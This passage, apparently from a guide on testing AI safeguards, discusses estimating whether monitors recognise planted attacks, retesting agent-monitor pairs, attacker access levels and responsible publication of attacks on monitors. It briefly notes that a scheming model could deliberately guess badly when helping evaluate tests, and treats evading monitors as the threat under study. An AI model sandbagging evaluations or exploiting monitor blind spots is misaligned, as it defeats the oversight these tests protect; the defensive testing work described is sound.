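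Estimating $\delta$ is the hard part. A tester can ask models at least as capable as the monitor to guess which cases are planted, but a scheming model could guess badly on purpose. Developers also have few real attacks to compare with the planted ones. They can compare planted harmless actions with genuine ones, which would expose giveaways such as an invented company name, but not anything peculiar to the planted attacks. The inequality is therefore more useful as a guide to what a test must achieve than as a source of firm numbers.

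The developer should repeat the tests when either the agent or the monitor changes. A new agent may write code that the old monitor can't follow, and a new monitor may be better at recognising tests. Each pair of agent and monitor has its own shared blind spots, so two agents and three monitors make six pairs to test. The AI Security Institute recommends planning regular reassessments even when the safeguards stay the same, because attackers keep finding new methods. Each retest should include some new attacks, because the old ones are by then a static test and a model may have seen them in training.

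### Cost, access and publication

Thorough testing takes a lot of work, but a tester can do the easiest parts first. Carlini and Wagner began with an attacker who didn't know about the detector, because a defence that fails against that attacker will fail against better ones. Most checks for warning signs require only a few more runs of an attack the tester already has. Expensive work, such as paying a red team for weeks, is necessary only if a defence has survived everything else and its failure would do serious harm. A developer who can't afford that work can still use the defence, but should claim only that it stops the attacks tried.

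Some developers object that testers give attackers unrealistic access. Carlini and colleagues accept that a test's design should depend on its purpose. A spam filter whose weights outsiders can't access needs a different test from a self-driving car's vision system, which is tested to find the worst case. Nasr and colleagues defend giving the attacker a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how much computing power it takes to break them. They don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day.

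That is reasonable for a filter that anyone can download. It is less reasonable for a monitor whose opponent can't practise against it, because the effort required may decide whether an attack ever happens. It is best to report results for attackers with several levels of access. If an attacker who knows only the general design does nearly as well as one who knows everything, secrecy adds little protection. If the gap is large, the developer learns which information to guard.

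Publishing attacks can help real attackers. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their automated methods, but argue that withholding them would be more dangerous, because developers would keep deploying defences that only appear to work. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the inventors of all thirteen defences before publishing, and offered them code or adversarial examples so they could check the results.

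Researchers who break a research classifier should normally publish everything, because the attack endangers nobody. Publishing a working attack on a deployed agent's monitor is riskier, partly because the text could end up in the next agent's training data. The AI Security Institute suggests sharing the full case for a safeguard with relevant outsiders and publishing a version without the sensitive details. For a monitor, the public version could include the threat model, the test design and the error rates, while the red team and the developer keep the attacks out of any training data.
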